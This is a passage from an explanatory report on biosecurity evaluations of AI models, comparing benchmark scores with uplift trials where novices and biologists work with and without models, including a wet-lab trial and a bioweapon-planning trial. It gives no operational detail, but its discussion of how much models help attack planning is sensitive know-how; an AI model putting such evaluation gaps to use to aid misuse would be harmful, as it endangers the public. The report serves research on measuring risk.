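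The scores are low partly because Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that a model passed too easily. The answer key also reflects one laboratory's decisions, and another good laboratory might have chosen differently. Each agent attempted each task only once, and the 95% intervals for the two best agents run from about 33% to 49%.

### Simulated and real laboratories

In ABC-Bench, the model did better on a real robot than in simulation. The AI Scientists' Last Exam (AISLE), a much larger experiment, found the reverse. It connected seven language models to automated laboratories and ran 4,079 real experiments with harmless, cheap chemistry. In one task, the model had to find a mixture of liquids that gave a target colour. The model proposed a recipe, the machines made and measured it, and the model used the result to choose the next one, usually for up to 12 rounds.

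DeepTech reports that GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 at finding recipes in simulation and 16.46 on real equipment. With eight ingredients, none of the 54 real runs met the strict target.

The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. SecureBio's robot followed a procedure already known to work, and the model's mistakes produced exact error messages. In AISLE the model had to discover the recipe and interpret a numerical result. A bad result might have come from a poor recipe, an inaccurate measurement or a faulty pipette.

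The AISLE team also tested repair directly by secretly making the pipettes inaccurate partway through some runs. The models got back to the target in 12 of 20 runs. Claude retested an old recipe, saw that the result had changed and concluded that something was wrong with the system, but it kept mixing data from before and after the change and recovered only in the last round. Kimi noticed the same kind of inconsistency but attributed it to noise and never recovered. Gemini had the best score for finding recipes but failed to recover in any of its three runs, so a model can be good at a task and still fail to repair it when something goes wrong.

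Physical handling also caused problems. As the models directed the machines to measure out thicker resins, the share of attempts that met the target fell from 86.9% to 32.9%. Tacit knowledge of how to handle a sticky liquid is hard to get from text, even when a robot moves the pipette for the model.

These results matter for a test in the GPT-6.2 system card, which Turner quotes. Sequitur Research asked GPT-6.2 Astra to carry out several weeks of simulated laboratory work, in which it had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms and design a two-stage check of its first findings. The model had to plan the experiment, operate instruments, handle samples, recover from mistakes and interpret data, with no further guidance after the run started. No other test here covers as much of a project in a single run.

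The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, which most people who might misuse a model don't have. It also can't include a problem its designers didn't anticipate, such as a resin that sticks to the pipette. OpenAI says it has no threshold yet for worrying uplift on this test. Without one, a developer can use the result to track progress but can't easily use it to argue that a model is unable to provide such uplift.

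### Do question tests and agentic tasks rank models alike?

If a quiz predicts agentic ability, models that score higher on the quiz should also do better on agentic tasks. This is hard to check because developers and outside testers rarely publish both kinds of score for the same models under similar conditions. Two pairs from late 2026 come closest.

The first pair is GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model scored about three points higher on VCT. But SecureBio found that it scored three points lower, 69.8% against 72.8%, on an agentic task, an advanced version of ABC-Bench's task with no published method. SecureBio used versions of both models without safeguards. The newer model also scored lower on SecureBio's molecular biology test, which is closer in subject to a DNA-design task than virology is. Two of the four question tests favored each model, so two would have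 agreed with the agentic result whichever model had scored higher on it.

In the second pair, Claude Opus 5.5 scored a few points higher than GPT-6 Astra on VCT, and the two tied on choosing the next experiment.

Neither pair is good evidence for or against the quizzes. The models in each pair score so close together that chance could explain their order on either test. Two unrelated tests would also agree on half of all pairs by chance, so even five independent pairs would all agree about 3% of the time. A proper check would give both kinds of test to a dozen or more models of widely different ability, with refusals switched off, and then look separately at models released around the same time. ABC-Bench already has results for eight models, and running VCT on the same versions would take far less work than the agentic tasks have already taken.

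## Trials with novices at a keyboard

A novice using a model may do worse than the model would alone if she asks the wrong question or rejects a right answer, or better if she checks its work and looks things up. Keyboard trials measure how well the two do together, but companies seldom run them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared seven AI developers in *Human uplift trials* (2025) and found that only Anthropic had reported such a trial.

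The early trials found little evidence of uplift. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 100 participants and saw at most a mild gain in accuracy, which wasn't statistically significant. RAND, a policy research organisation, found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a language model. But RAND had only 15 teams, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), so its trial could have missed a fairly large effect. Both trials also predate reasoning models.

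### Eight sets of tasks, with and without AI

Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, ran a much broader trial with SecureBio. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) describes 57 participants with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Ten of them, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered questions from six tests over two months, alternating between working with AI and without it. The other 47 had backgrounds in science or engineering and could program. Each usually did one long task, with or without AI, from either ABC-Bench or a multi-part virology design exercise.

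Participants had up to 90 minutes for a VCT question and up to 13 hours for the virology exercise. The AI group could consult several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from about halfway through the study, Claude Opus 4. The control group could use the internet, with AI search summaries switched off.

After statistical adjustment, AI raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. But 17 is only about three and a half times 5. The 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares right answers per wrong answer. An accuracy of 5% means odds of 0.05/0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives odds of 0.219, and converting back gives

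0.219 / (1 + 0.219) = 0.18,

or 18%. The same odds ratio would take a group from 50% to 81%, which is only 1.6 times as accurate, so the figure means little without the baseline.

The table gives mean scores as percentages. A dash means that the paper doesn't state a figure in its text.

| Test | Novices, internet only | Novices with AI | Models alone | Experts without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1 | 27.7 | – | 22.2 |
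| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4 | 41.3 | 41.1 (average) | 31.0 |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3 | 49.2 (best) | 32.5 |
| LAB-Bench | – | 42.2 | 60.5 (best) | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | – | 27.8 | 10.7 (average); 21.1 (best) | – |
| ABC-Bench, fragment design | 16.7 | 77.8 | – | – |
| Long-form virology | 58.2 | 53.4 | – | – |

Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert baseline, including VCT. That is striking for people who had studied film or English, but the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

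The ratio on VCT, more than five to one, is less reliable than it looks because the novices without AI scored little better than the 3% or so expected from guessing. The trial used 60 VCT questions with two participants each, so their 5.1% probably represents about three right answers, and one more would have cut the ratio to about four. The gap of more than 20 points is a better summary because a few lucky answers would not change it much. It still depends on only ten people, who answered all the questions from the six shorter tests.

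### How much of the model's ability reaches the user

The best model alone outscored the novices using AI on most of the tests, and it scored nearly twice as high on the molecular biology test. On VCT, the novices scored 27.7%, while o3, one of the models they could use, scored 42.0% in SecureBio's runs for OpenAI.

A simple model puts a number on this loss. Suppose that a novice adopts the AI's answer on a fraction *d* of the questions and otherwise does as well as the control group. If the AI alone scores *M* and the control group scores *C*, the novice's expected score is

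T = dM + (1 − d)C,

and so d = (T − C)/(M − C). With o3's score as *M*, *d* is 0.61 on VCT. On the Human Pathogen test, where SecureBio measured o3 at 58.3%, it is 0.65. The novices therefore got a little over three-fifths of o3's lead over the internet. These are rough figures, because SecureBio ran o3 on the full tests and the novices also used other models.

Part of the loss came from novices not knowing which answers to trust. Zhang and colleagues report that 83% of the participants with AI tried to verify its output, and about half expressed uncertainty when comparing models' answers. In one VCT question, Claude and Gemini disagreed about whether water was suitable for a certain step, and the participant had to research it separately. Participants who deferred more to the AI tended to score higher. That makes sense on these tests, since the models were usually better than the novices,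 but copying is risky in a real experiment, where one wrong step can ruin the rest.

The participants were also overconfident. When those with AI said they were 100% sure, they were right only about 45% of the time, compared with 35% for the control group. The model's own test score does not measure how often people would fail by acting on such answers.

Some of the evidence about behaviour is weaker. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to label the participants' written comments, and it labelled 22% of the control participants as mentioning AI refusals, although they had no AI. The finding that nearly 90% of the participants with AI gave no sign of trouble getting past safeguards relies on the same labelling. That figure would also include anyone who met a refusal but didn't write about it.

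On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, the novices with AI beat even the best model, but only by about one question out of the 18 used in the trial. Zhang and colleagues suggest that working back and forth with a model is especially useful on less structured problems. That may be true, but the novices could also search the web, whereas the models answered from a single prompt. A few participants found the questions posted online, and the researchers ended that part of the study early.

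Long-form virology was the only set of tasks on which AI gave no benefit. The control group scored slightly higher, though not significantly so. Zhang and colleagues think this is because they gave every participant the key scientific paper, so the task mainly required reading rather than searching. One control participant wrote that an AI seemed less necessary here because there was little information to find. O'Brien and colleagues similarly found that their filtered models did well once they had the relevant passage.

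If that explanation is right, much of the uplift on the other tasks came from finding and condensing information, and a novice who already has the right document gains much less from AI. However, only about 15 people did the virology exercise, too few to rule out a moderate gain. The researchers also accidentally left one instruction out of the participants' version. The omission affected both groups, so it can't easily explain why AI didn't help, but it makes the participants' scores hard to compare with the models' scores.

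### When the outcome is another quiz

Six of the eight sets of tasks are question tests, and developers run several of them on models directly. This makes some agreement between quiz scores and uplift inevitable. Rearranging the equation above gives the uplift as

T − C = d(M − C).

If *d* stays the same, a model that scores higher on the quiz will always produce more uplift on that quiz. This would be true of a quiz on any subject, including medieval history.

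Zhang and colleagues' trial shows that *d* is well above zero, which nobody could have learned from the models' scores. The novices could ask a model useful questions and recognise many of the good answers. But every VCT question already described the problem, so researchers need an outcome other than VCT to learn whether VCT predicts help for a novice who has to describe the problem herself. For the same reason, Vaccaro and colleagues' forecasting equation would seem more accurate than it is if its uplift figures came from the same benchmarks as its inputs.

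### Anthropic's planning trial

A trial in which people write a plan avoids some of this circularity, because participants have no answer options and must decide what to ask.

In 2025, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group used the internet, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans against a detailed rubric. Anthropic reports these scores in the Claude Opus 4 system card:

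| Group | Mean score | Multiple of the control score |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13 | – |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11 | 1.70 |
| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13 | 2.53 |

Every participant's plan contained critical failures, so even a large rise in the average score did not produce a workable plan.

The multiples here are ratios of scores, so they aren't comparable with Zhang and colleagues' 4.16, which is an odds ratio. If we treat Anthropic's scores as accuracies, the odds ratio for Claude Opus 4 is (63/37)/(25/75), or 5.1. On that measure, the effect for Claude Opus 4 is larger than Zhang and colleagues', even though its multiple of 2.53 is smaller than 4.16.

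Anthropic had set two thresholds. A multiple of 2.8 or less would mean acceptable risk, while a multiple of 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would mean significant additional risk. Ho and Berg object that five times a score of 25% is 125%. This makes sense only if the scale goes above 100%, and Anthropic doesn't state the scale's range or what the rubric contains.

The alternative threshold is a raw uplift of 0.8. Ho and Berg guess that raw uplift means the difference between the groups' scores divided by the AI group's score. On that definition, 0.8 is equivalent to a multiple of 5, and with a control score of 25%, even an AI-group score of 100% would give only 0.75. If raw uplift is instead the plain difference, the AI group would need to score 105%. So if the scale stops at 100%, no model could have crossed the upper threshold in this trial.

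The lower threshold, at 70%, was reachable. Claude Opus 4 came close enough that Anthropic could not rule out the level of risk it was testing for, and the company released the model with stronger safeguards. But the multiple is very sensitive to the control group's average. If that average had been 22% instead of 25%, the same 63% would have been a multiple of 2.86, which is above the threshold. With so few people and such varied scores, chance could easily move the control average by three points. A threshold set in percentage points would be less sensitive to small changes in a low baseline.

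Anthropic itself calls text-based trials much weaker proxies than real-world scenarios, which involve tacit knowledge, access to materials and persistence.

In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for a virology procedure, compared with a group using the internet alone (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). This is again an odds ratio, so it could describe a rise from 5% to 20% or from 50% to 82%. The institute grades protocols on a ten-point rubric, on which a score below five means that something essential is missing. It checked the rubric against real laboratory results for selected protocols, which ties its grades a little more closely to laboratory work than those from an ordinary marking scheme.

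### Trials with 2026 models

Anthropic's later trials mostly use trained biologists, so they measure help to experts rather than novices. In a trial reported in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates had 16 working hours to write a complete virology protocol. The rubric lists 18 critical failures, any one of which would ruin the procedure. The 12 people using Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 of these failures, and the 10 using an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 6.6. Five runs of Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0. The biologists did not measurably improve on the model's own work, but the groups are too small to show that they made it worse.

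Two months later, Anthropic paired biologists with people skilled at using language models. The six pairs used Claude Mythos 5 to plan how to defend a crop against a hypothetical disease. Two of the three pairs with general microbiologists beat all three pairs with plant disease specialists. Perhaps skill with the model mattered more than specialist knowledge. If so, the loss that Zhang and colleagues found may shrink as people get better at using AI. But six pairs is a very small sample, and the exercise can't measure uplift because no pair worked without AI.

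Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 gave non-experts significant uplift in chemistry over a control group that had only the internet. The model helped more when the user had more scientific expertise, so a single score for the model can't capture how much it would help a given user.

The largest planning trial suggests the opposite. Gupta and colleagues, at Amazon and the research firm Nemesys Insights, collected plans from 527 non-expert teams for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios. Participants in the biology and chemistry parts had taken at least one relevant college-level course but had no degree in the subject. Some planned with a pre-release model from the start. Others planned with a search engine for six hours, and about half of these revised their plans with the model the next day.

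Gupta and colleagues counted a gain as material only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the scale, and appeared in both new and revised plans. They found no material uplift in biology or chemistry, but did find it in the radiological part. The rule is strict, but the revision comparison favours the model, because nobody revised a plan without it, so the extra four hours alone could have improved the plans. With more than 40 plans in each group, the study would also probably have detected a gain as large as the one in Anthropic's trial. The two trials therefore probably disagree because of differences in the models, the tasks or the grading.

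Experts nevertheless rated the model's instruction as at least as good as an expert's in 69% of chemistry cases and 19% of biology cases. Gupta and colleagues conclude that expert-level instruction no longer distinguishes models that give uplift from those that don't. This is the most direct evidence from a keyboard trial that good answers don't guarantee the user a better result.

The experts were only estimating whether written plans would work. Trials can test this directly by having novices carry out harmless laboratory tasks. In the largest such trial so far, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), AI did not raise the share of novices who finished the tasks.

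## Trials with novices in a laboratory

Active Site, a research non-profit that measures what AI can do in synthetic biology, ran this trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. It recruited 153 people who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the techniques involved. Most were undergraduates, and about half came from biological subjects. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus AI. They then had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory, or about four weeks of full-time work.

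The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3 from the start and GPT-5 for roughly the last two weeks. Active Site chose these models because they scored highly on ProtocolQA, VCT and tests of DNA assembly. This makes the trial the most direct check so far on whether such scores predict how much a model helps a real person. The models ran without the filters that developers use to block dangerous answers, so filtering can't explain the result.

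No group used a low-scoring model, so the trial gives only one data point on how quiz scores relate to practical ability. It can show whether high-scoring models help novices a lot, but not whether a model that scores ten points higher would help more.

The participants attempted five tasks. The first was to measure small volumes of liquid accurately, and the last was to measure the amount of RNA in a sample. The three core tasks were to keep human cells alive over several generations, assemble pieces of DNA, and produce a harmless virus in cells. These represent the main stages of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but Active Site used low-risk materials and kept the tasks separate so that the products could not be combined into anything dangerous.

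The instructions gave little more than the goal of each task. Participants had to find a protocol, work out how to use the equipment, and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to a group. Nobody could ask another person for help, and the internet group could read discussion forums but not post on them. The scientists who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

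### More progress, but no more finishers

The table shows the percentage of each group that completed each task. The last two columns show the completion rates the organisers assumed, based on pilot work, when deciding how many people to recruit.

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Assumed with AI | Assumed internet only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids | 82 | 78 | – | – |
| Cell culture | 68.8 | 55.3 | 58 | 53 |
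| DNA assembly | 16 | 18 | 85.5 | 58.5 |
| Virus production | 18 | 12 | 63 | 42 |
| RNA measurement | 10 | 7 | – | – |
| All three core tasks | 5.2 | 6.6 | 40.4 | 18.8 |

The main outcome, chosen in advance, was the share of people who finished all three core tasks. Four people with AI and five without it did so. The organisers' forecast for cell culture without AI was close, but DNA assembly and virus production were far harder than they had expected. They had expected AI to help most with DNA assembly, by 27 points, but this was the only task on which the AI group did slightly worse.

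AI probably helped with cell culture. The difference between the groups just missed statistical significance (P = 0.059) on a one-sided test for a benefit, and a two-sided test would have given roughly 0.1. Among the 128 people who attended nearly all the sessions, the gap was wider, with 79.7% of AI users succeeding against 62.5% of the control group (P = 0.025). In the full groups, AI users succeeded about six days sooner. Some caution is warranted because this was one of several comparisons and the analysis did not correct for that.

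Because so few people finished the harder tasks, the trial's statisticians also built a model, after seeing the data, that pools the results of all five tasks. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports a 1.42-fold increase in success on a typical task of this kind, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. That increase would raise a 20% success rate to about 28%. Under the model, the probability that AI helps at all is about 85%.

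Fewer participants finished the core sequence with AI than without it, yet the pooled estimate is that AI raised the chance of finishing by about a third. That estimate uses results from the other tasks, mainly by assuming that if AI helps with one task, it is likely to help with the next. The assumption seems reasonable for tasks that mostly involve following a procedure, but it is harder to defend for DNA assembly, where participants first had to solve a puzzle on a computer.

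The trial also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people completed each. The AI group was ahead at 21 of them, all except the final step of DNA assembly. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has also passed the first four. More people in the AI group began each task, and a group that starts with a lead will tend to keep it. A better guide is the estimated probability that AI helped people get further, which was between 81% and 96% for each of the four tasks.

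### What so few successes can show

The core result is too imprecise to show whether AI helped, hurt or made no difference. The risk ratio, which is the AI group's success rate divided by the other group's, is 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That range is compatible with AI either cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubling it. If two more people in the AI group had finished, the ratio would have been about 1.2.

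Random assignment could easily have put two people in the other group. If success at DNA assembly had been unrelated to success at virus production, about two people in each group would have managed both. At least four did in one group and five in the other, so a few able or determined participants, assigned to groups by chance, account for much of the result.

With a success rate as low as the internet group's 6.6%, this trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Doubling the odds would have raised the success rate to about 12%.

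The trial's result can still be used to test earlier predictions. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 virologists, biosecurity experts and "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) to forecast the outcome before it was known. The median forecast was that 27% of participants would finish with AI and 12% without. If the true rate with AI had been 27%, about 21 people should have finished, and the chance of four or fewer finishing would have been about one in a million.

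But the forecasters had also overestimated how often the internet group would succeed, so part of their mistake was underestimating how hard the work was. Their median forecasts for the two groups imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval for that ratio. The same medians imply a gain of 15 percentage points, but a rough 95% interval for the observed difference runs from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 6. So the trial rules out the large absolute gain that people expected, but not the relative one. The relative gain matters more when thousands of beginners try, because a doubled rate would mean twice as many successes, even though any single beginner with a 12% chance would still probably fail.

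The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate. Their median forecast was 40% with AI and 30% without, compared with 16% and 8% for the superforecasters. With only 17 virologists, the difference between the groups could be due to chance. People who have done this work for years may also have forgotten how hard it is to start.

Three months later, after learning the result, 65 of the forecasters gave new estimates of the chance that people would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also expected only 7% of an AI group to finish if someone repeated the trial with 2026 models. They based that forecast on the published result, before anyone had looked closely at why so many people had failed at DNA assembly.

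### Where the DNA task went wrong

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) describes how researchers from SecureBio and RAND reviewed the participants' notebooks and their conversations with the models. They concentrated on a part of the DNA task that involves no laboratory work. Each participant had to compare sequences on a screen to work out which of 17 listed DNA pieces would join to make the required product, and by which method. A good language model ought to be able to help with this.

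The notebooks showed that many participants had requested several pieces, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones at the bench. The original analysis counted these requests as correct, so this step appeared to have gone well and the later failures looked like poor bench technique. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, 56 were recorded as asking for the right ones, but only 12 went on to make the correct DNA.

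The researchers therefore looked at what each person used in their last attempt.

| Stage of the DNA task | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Joined the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right DNA pieces | 33 |
| Also used the right method | 29 |
| Made the correct DNA | 12 |

Only 29 people had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The original count was 12 out of 56 (21%). Of the 65 people who failed, 17 never requested any materials, 31 had a plan that could not work, and 17 had a workable plan but failed in the lab. Those who never requested materials probably include many of the 13 people in the group who dropped out or missed too many sessions.

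Rodriguez and colleagues say that the hands-on success rate could be "as high as" 41%, and there are good reasons to treat this as an upper estimate. The people who found the right plan may have been more careful or more able than the rest, who would then have done worse at the bench even with the same plan. Counting only each person's last attempt also raises the figure. Someone who began with the right pieces, failed because of clumsy technique, blamed the pieces and switched to others would count as a planning failure. If five people had done this, the rate would be 12 out of 34, or 35%. The 41% figure is also based on only 29 people, so chance alone leaves a range of roughly 26% to 59%.

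Even so, bad plans clearly blocked a large share of the group, and many of those plans came from the models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* also reports that the models often produced incorrect sequences and named the wrong materials. AI users submitted their first request sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials at similar rates.

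Active Site had chosen the models partly for their performance on questions about DNA assembly, but DNA assembly was the only task on which they gave no visible advantage. The most likely reason for this mismatch is that a LAB-Bench question already contains the information needed to answer it, whereas a novice has to know that the sequences matter, give them to the model, and ask something precise enough to get a usable reply.

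Correcting the models' mistakes could have doubled the number of AI users who finished the core sequence without changing the trial's main result. Suppose all 60 people who requested materials had used a workable plan, and 41% of them had made the correct DNA. That would be about 25 people, or 32% of the group. If a third of them had gone on to finish the core sequence, as in the real trial, about eight people would have finished, or 11%. This estimate is generous because it relies on the 41% success rate, yet the trial still could not have reliably detected the difference between 11% and the internet group's 6.6%.

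Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly written prompts much better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. That seems likely for the planning step. Putting a participant's old question to a new model can show that the model avoids an earlier error, but not what she would have done with the better answer or whether she would have recognised it as better.

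Results of this kind tend to age quickly. In *The shelf life of LLM findings*, Queen and Zou (2026) tested 50 widely cited findings about language models on 20 newer models. By September 2026, 44% of the findings had largely disappeared and another 34% had become much weaker. Most of those that disappeared described mistakes that newer models no longer make, and choosing the wrong DNA pieces looks like that kind of mistake. A better model won't by itself remove beginners' difficulty in handling cells and liquids, although it might teach them faster.

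### A pilot at Los Alamos

A much smaller trial had already tested the use of a reasoning model in a laboratory. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, recruited ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The recruits had to put a supplied piece of DNA into bacteria and get the bacteria to make a harmless protein. The work took three days, and each person could try twice. Five people could use only the internet, and the other five could also use OpenAI's o1.

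On the first attempt, three people with o1 completed all three days, compared with one person without it. After two attempts, four people with o1 and three without had done so. A chemical test then confirmed the protein for three people with o1 and two without, so one finisher in each group had produced no detectable protein. The final difference of one person is compatible with almost any effect of AI, including a negative one.

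Staff also helped anyone who got stuck in either group. This may have hidden some of the benefit of AI, since people without a model had more to gain from an expert's hint. Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that their task was too easy to separate the groups, because most people could finish it without AI. In Active Site's trial, by contrast, so few people finished in either group that the main comparison had little statistical power. A good task for such a trial would be one that few people could finish without AI but many could finish with excellent advice. Such a task is hard to find without first testing candidates on many volunteers.

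The team's observations were more informative than the scores. In early runs with a version of ChatGPT that used video and voice, the model repeatedly gave instructions to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Volunteers found the video and voice distracting and went back to reading text. The team then switched to o1 with its "deep research" mode, which seemed to solve the problem of invented buttons, but people complained that its long answers slowed them down. An examiner might give full marks to a long, thorough answer that would hinder someone doing laboratory work.

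Romero-Severson and colleagues propose using large trials to find exactly where AI helps people and where it fails them, then turning those points into tests to run on every new model. The SecureBio and RAND work on DNA pieces comes close to this. Like VCT and ProtocolQA, it has a known right answer, but it also includes the novices' own prompts and a record of what they did next.

### Hands, advice or questions?

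Researchers disagree about why good test scores turned into so little practical help. The oldest explanation is tacit knowledge. Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, argues that people learn laboratory skills from hands-on mentors and that reading cannot replace those mentors. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who has studied the history of weapons programmes, makes a related argument in the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*. She thinks that biological weapons are not easy to make just because anyone can buy the technology, since access to it was never the main barrier.

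Jia, Bostock, Mak and their co-authors at SecureBio (2026) reply in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* that "tacit knowledge" covers skills of very different difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn manual techniques such as pipetting in days with supervision, or weeks without it. They estimate weeks to months for learning to run a whole protocol without missing a step or to spot common failures, and years for learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes. They agree that this last skill is a real barrier for novices, but argue that policymakers should not count on inexperience alone to keep people out. They cite the 7,500 students who compete in iGEM each year as evidence that the basics are learnable. Those students have advisers and teammates, however, so they are better evidence that beginners learn quickly with help than that they learn quickly alone.

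The Active Site results fit this scale fairly well. After the equivalent of four working weeks, about 80% of each group could measure liquids accurately. More than half of the internet group kept human cells alive through several generations without a teacher, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest claims for mentorship. Few people in either group completed the longer tasks. But a sceptic can point out that both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, as one would expect if people need to see a technique to copy it, and that 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan for the DNA task still failed.

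Hands-on skill was an obstacle, though a smaller one than the first analysis implied. The trial can't show how much good advice could reduce it, because nobody in the trial had consistently good advice. One way to find out would be to add a third group whose members could send questions and photographs to a human expert. The remaining barrier would be physical if this group did no better than the others, but if it did much better, models would have a lot of room to improve as teachers.

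The participants may also have used the models badly. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, even though a photograph is often the easiest way for a beginner to show a model cells that look wrong. (This figure excludes Claude, whose records didn't include uploaded files.) Over eight weeks, the text each person exchanged with the models ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens (word fragments). AI users started with fairly high hopes of the models, but by the last week they thought the models had helped less than they had expected. Meanwhile, people in the internet group had become more convinced that AI would have helped them.

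Participants who used AI more, or uploaded more images, were not significantly more likely to succeed at cell culture, which counts against this explanation. This is weak evidence, because struggling participants have more reason to ask for help, and that could hide a benefit from heavier use.

People using a language model can do much worse than the model does alone. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* reports an experiment in which 1,298 people worked through medical scenarios, either with a language model or, in the control group, with any source they liked. Tested alone, the models, older ones such as GPT-4o, identified the relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases. People using them identified the conditions in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than the control group. Neither standard tests of medical knowledge nor conversations with simulated patients predicted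 how poorly the users did.

The novices who answered VCT questions could pass on an expert's description of the problem to a model, but a beginner in the laboratory might type only that her experiment didn't work.

Bad prompts are hard to separate from bad advice. If a participant asks which DNA pieces to use but leaves out the sequences, and the model guesses wrongly, both the question and the answer are at fault. A better model would ask for the sequences. The finding that 2026 models are less easily misled by poor prompts therefore matters as much as any gain in their knowledge of biology.

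To the extent that novices fail because they lack manual skill, no written test of a model will predict who succeeds. If they fail because the model gives wrong advice about DNA, a written test could have caught the problem, but the existing tests asked the wrong questions or worded them in ways that helped the model. If they fail because they write poor prompts, testers should use prompts written by novices instead of experts. The evidence from the DNA task points mostly to wrong advice, made worse by poor prompts, and testers can measure both without building a laboratory.

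### Should the participants be novices at all?

Trained people may benefit from AI earlier than beginners. A working biologist can ask precise questions, notice when an answer makes no sense, and supply the physical skill that the model lacks. If so, a trial with novices gives a late warning, because trained people will have been getting useful help for some time before beginners start to succeed. Past attacks also suggest that training matters. People with graduate degrees led the biological work of the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, and the anthrax letters of 2001 probably came from a senior biodefence researcher.

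The usual reply is that novices far outnumber experts. If one person in a million would misuse such help, that would be 300 people in a population of 300 million, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology doctorates. For the two groups to be equally dangerous, a person with a doctorate would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed.

Even a ratio as high as 1,500 is possible if a novice's chance is close to zero. The calculation assumes that experts and novices are equally likely to have bad intentions, and it ignores everyone with skills in between. Jia and colleagues cite an estimate that American universities awarded 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. Many of those graduates have handled cells and DNA but would need help with an unfamiliar procedure. Because they are numerous and already have some of the skills that the Active Site participants lacked,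 they may be the group whose abilities AI changes most.

In the Active Site trial, prior biology experience had no detectable effect on the benefit of AI for cell culture (P = 0.27). But the trial enrolled only novices, whose experience varied little, so it can't settle whether skilled users gain more. Results from the keyboard trials conflict on this question.

Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, wants researchers to start piloting trials with experts now. In a 2026 post for METR, which evaluates AI models, he warns that these will be much harder to run than trials with novices. Experts are difficult to recruit, and judging success in original research is harder than checking whether someone has completed a standard procedure. Experts also differ greatly from one another, so randomly assigning a small number of them can easily produce unequal groups. Researchers could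 reduce that problem by having each expert do one task with AI and a similar one without it, and comparing the results.

Time is an obstacle for any laboratory trial. Active Site needed four people for more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while its participants were working. Righetti therefore proposes running large trials about twice a year to check whether the quick tests used at each release are still informative. Money is less of an obstacle. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with his estimates of $0.4 million for VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench.

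Most of that cost is fixed, and Righetti says that it is straightforward to add another model once the participants are in place. A future trial could therefore give one group a current model and another an older one with a much lower VCT score. If the two groups did equally well in the laboratory, the developer could infer very little about practical help from the difference in scores.

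## How developers and critics read the scores when a model is released

Before releasing a model, a developer has to decide whether the model's test results call for special safeguards. This decision rests on expert judgement and is weaker evidence about uplift than a trial, because nobody observes whether the model helps anyone. Ho and Berg also point out that companies have an incentive to test or report too little, since a finding of danger brings extra restrictions. But a developer's explanation of its decision is a good record of what it thought the scores meant.

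### Ruling danger out

In 2024 some models still scored low enough to reassure their developers. Claude 3 Opus, for example, fell short of Anthropic's most conservative biological thresholds, according to Ho and Berg. The simplest form of the inability argument is to conclude from such a result that a model is safe. Anyone who makes this argument assumes that an attacker would need the ability being tested and that the testers saw the best the model could do.

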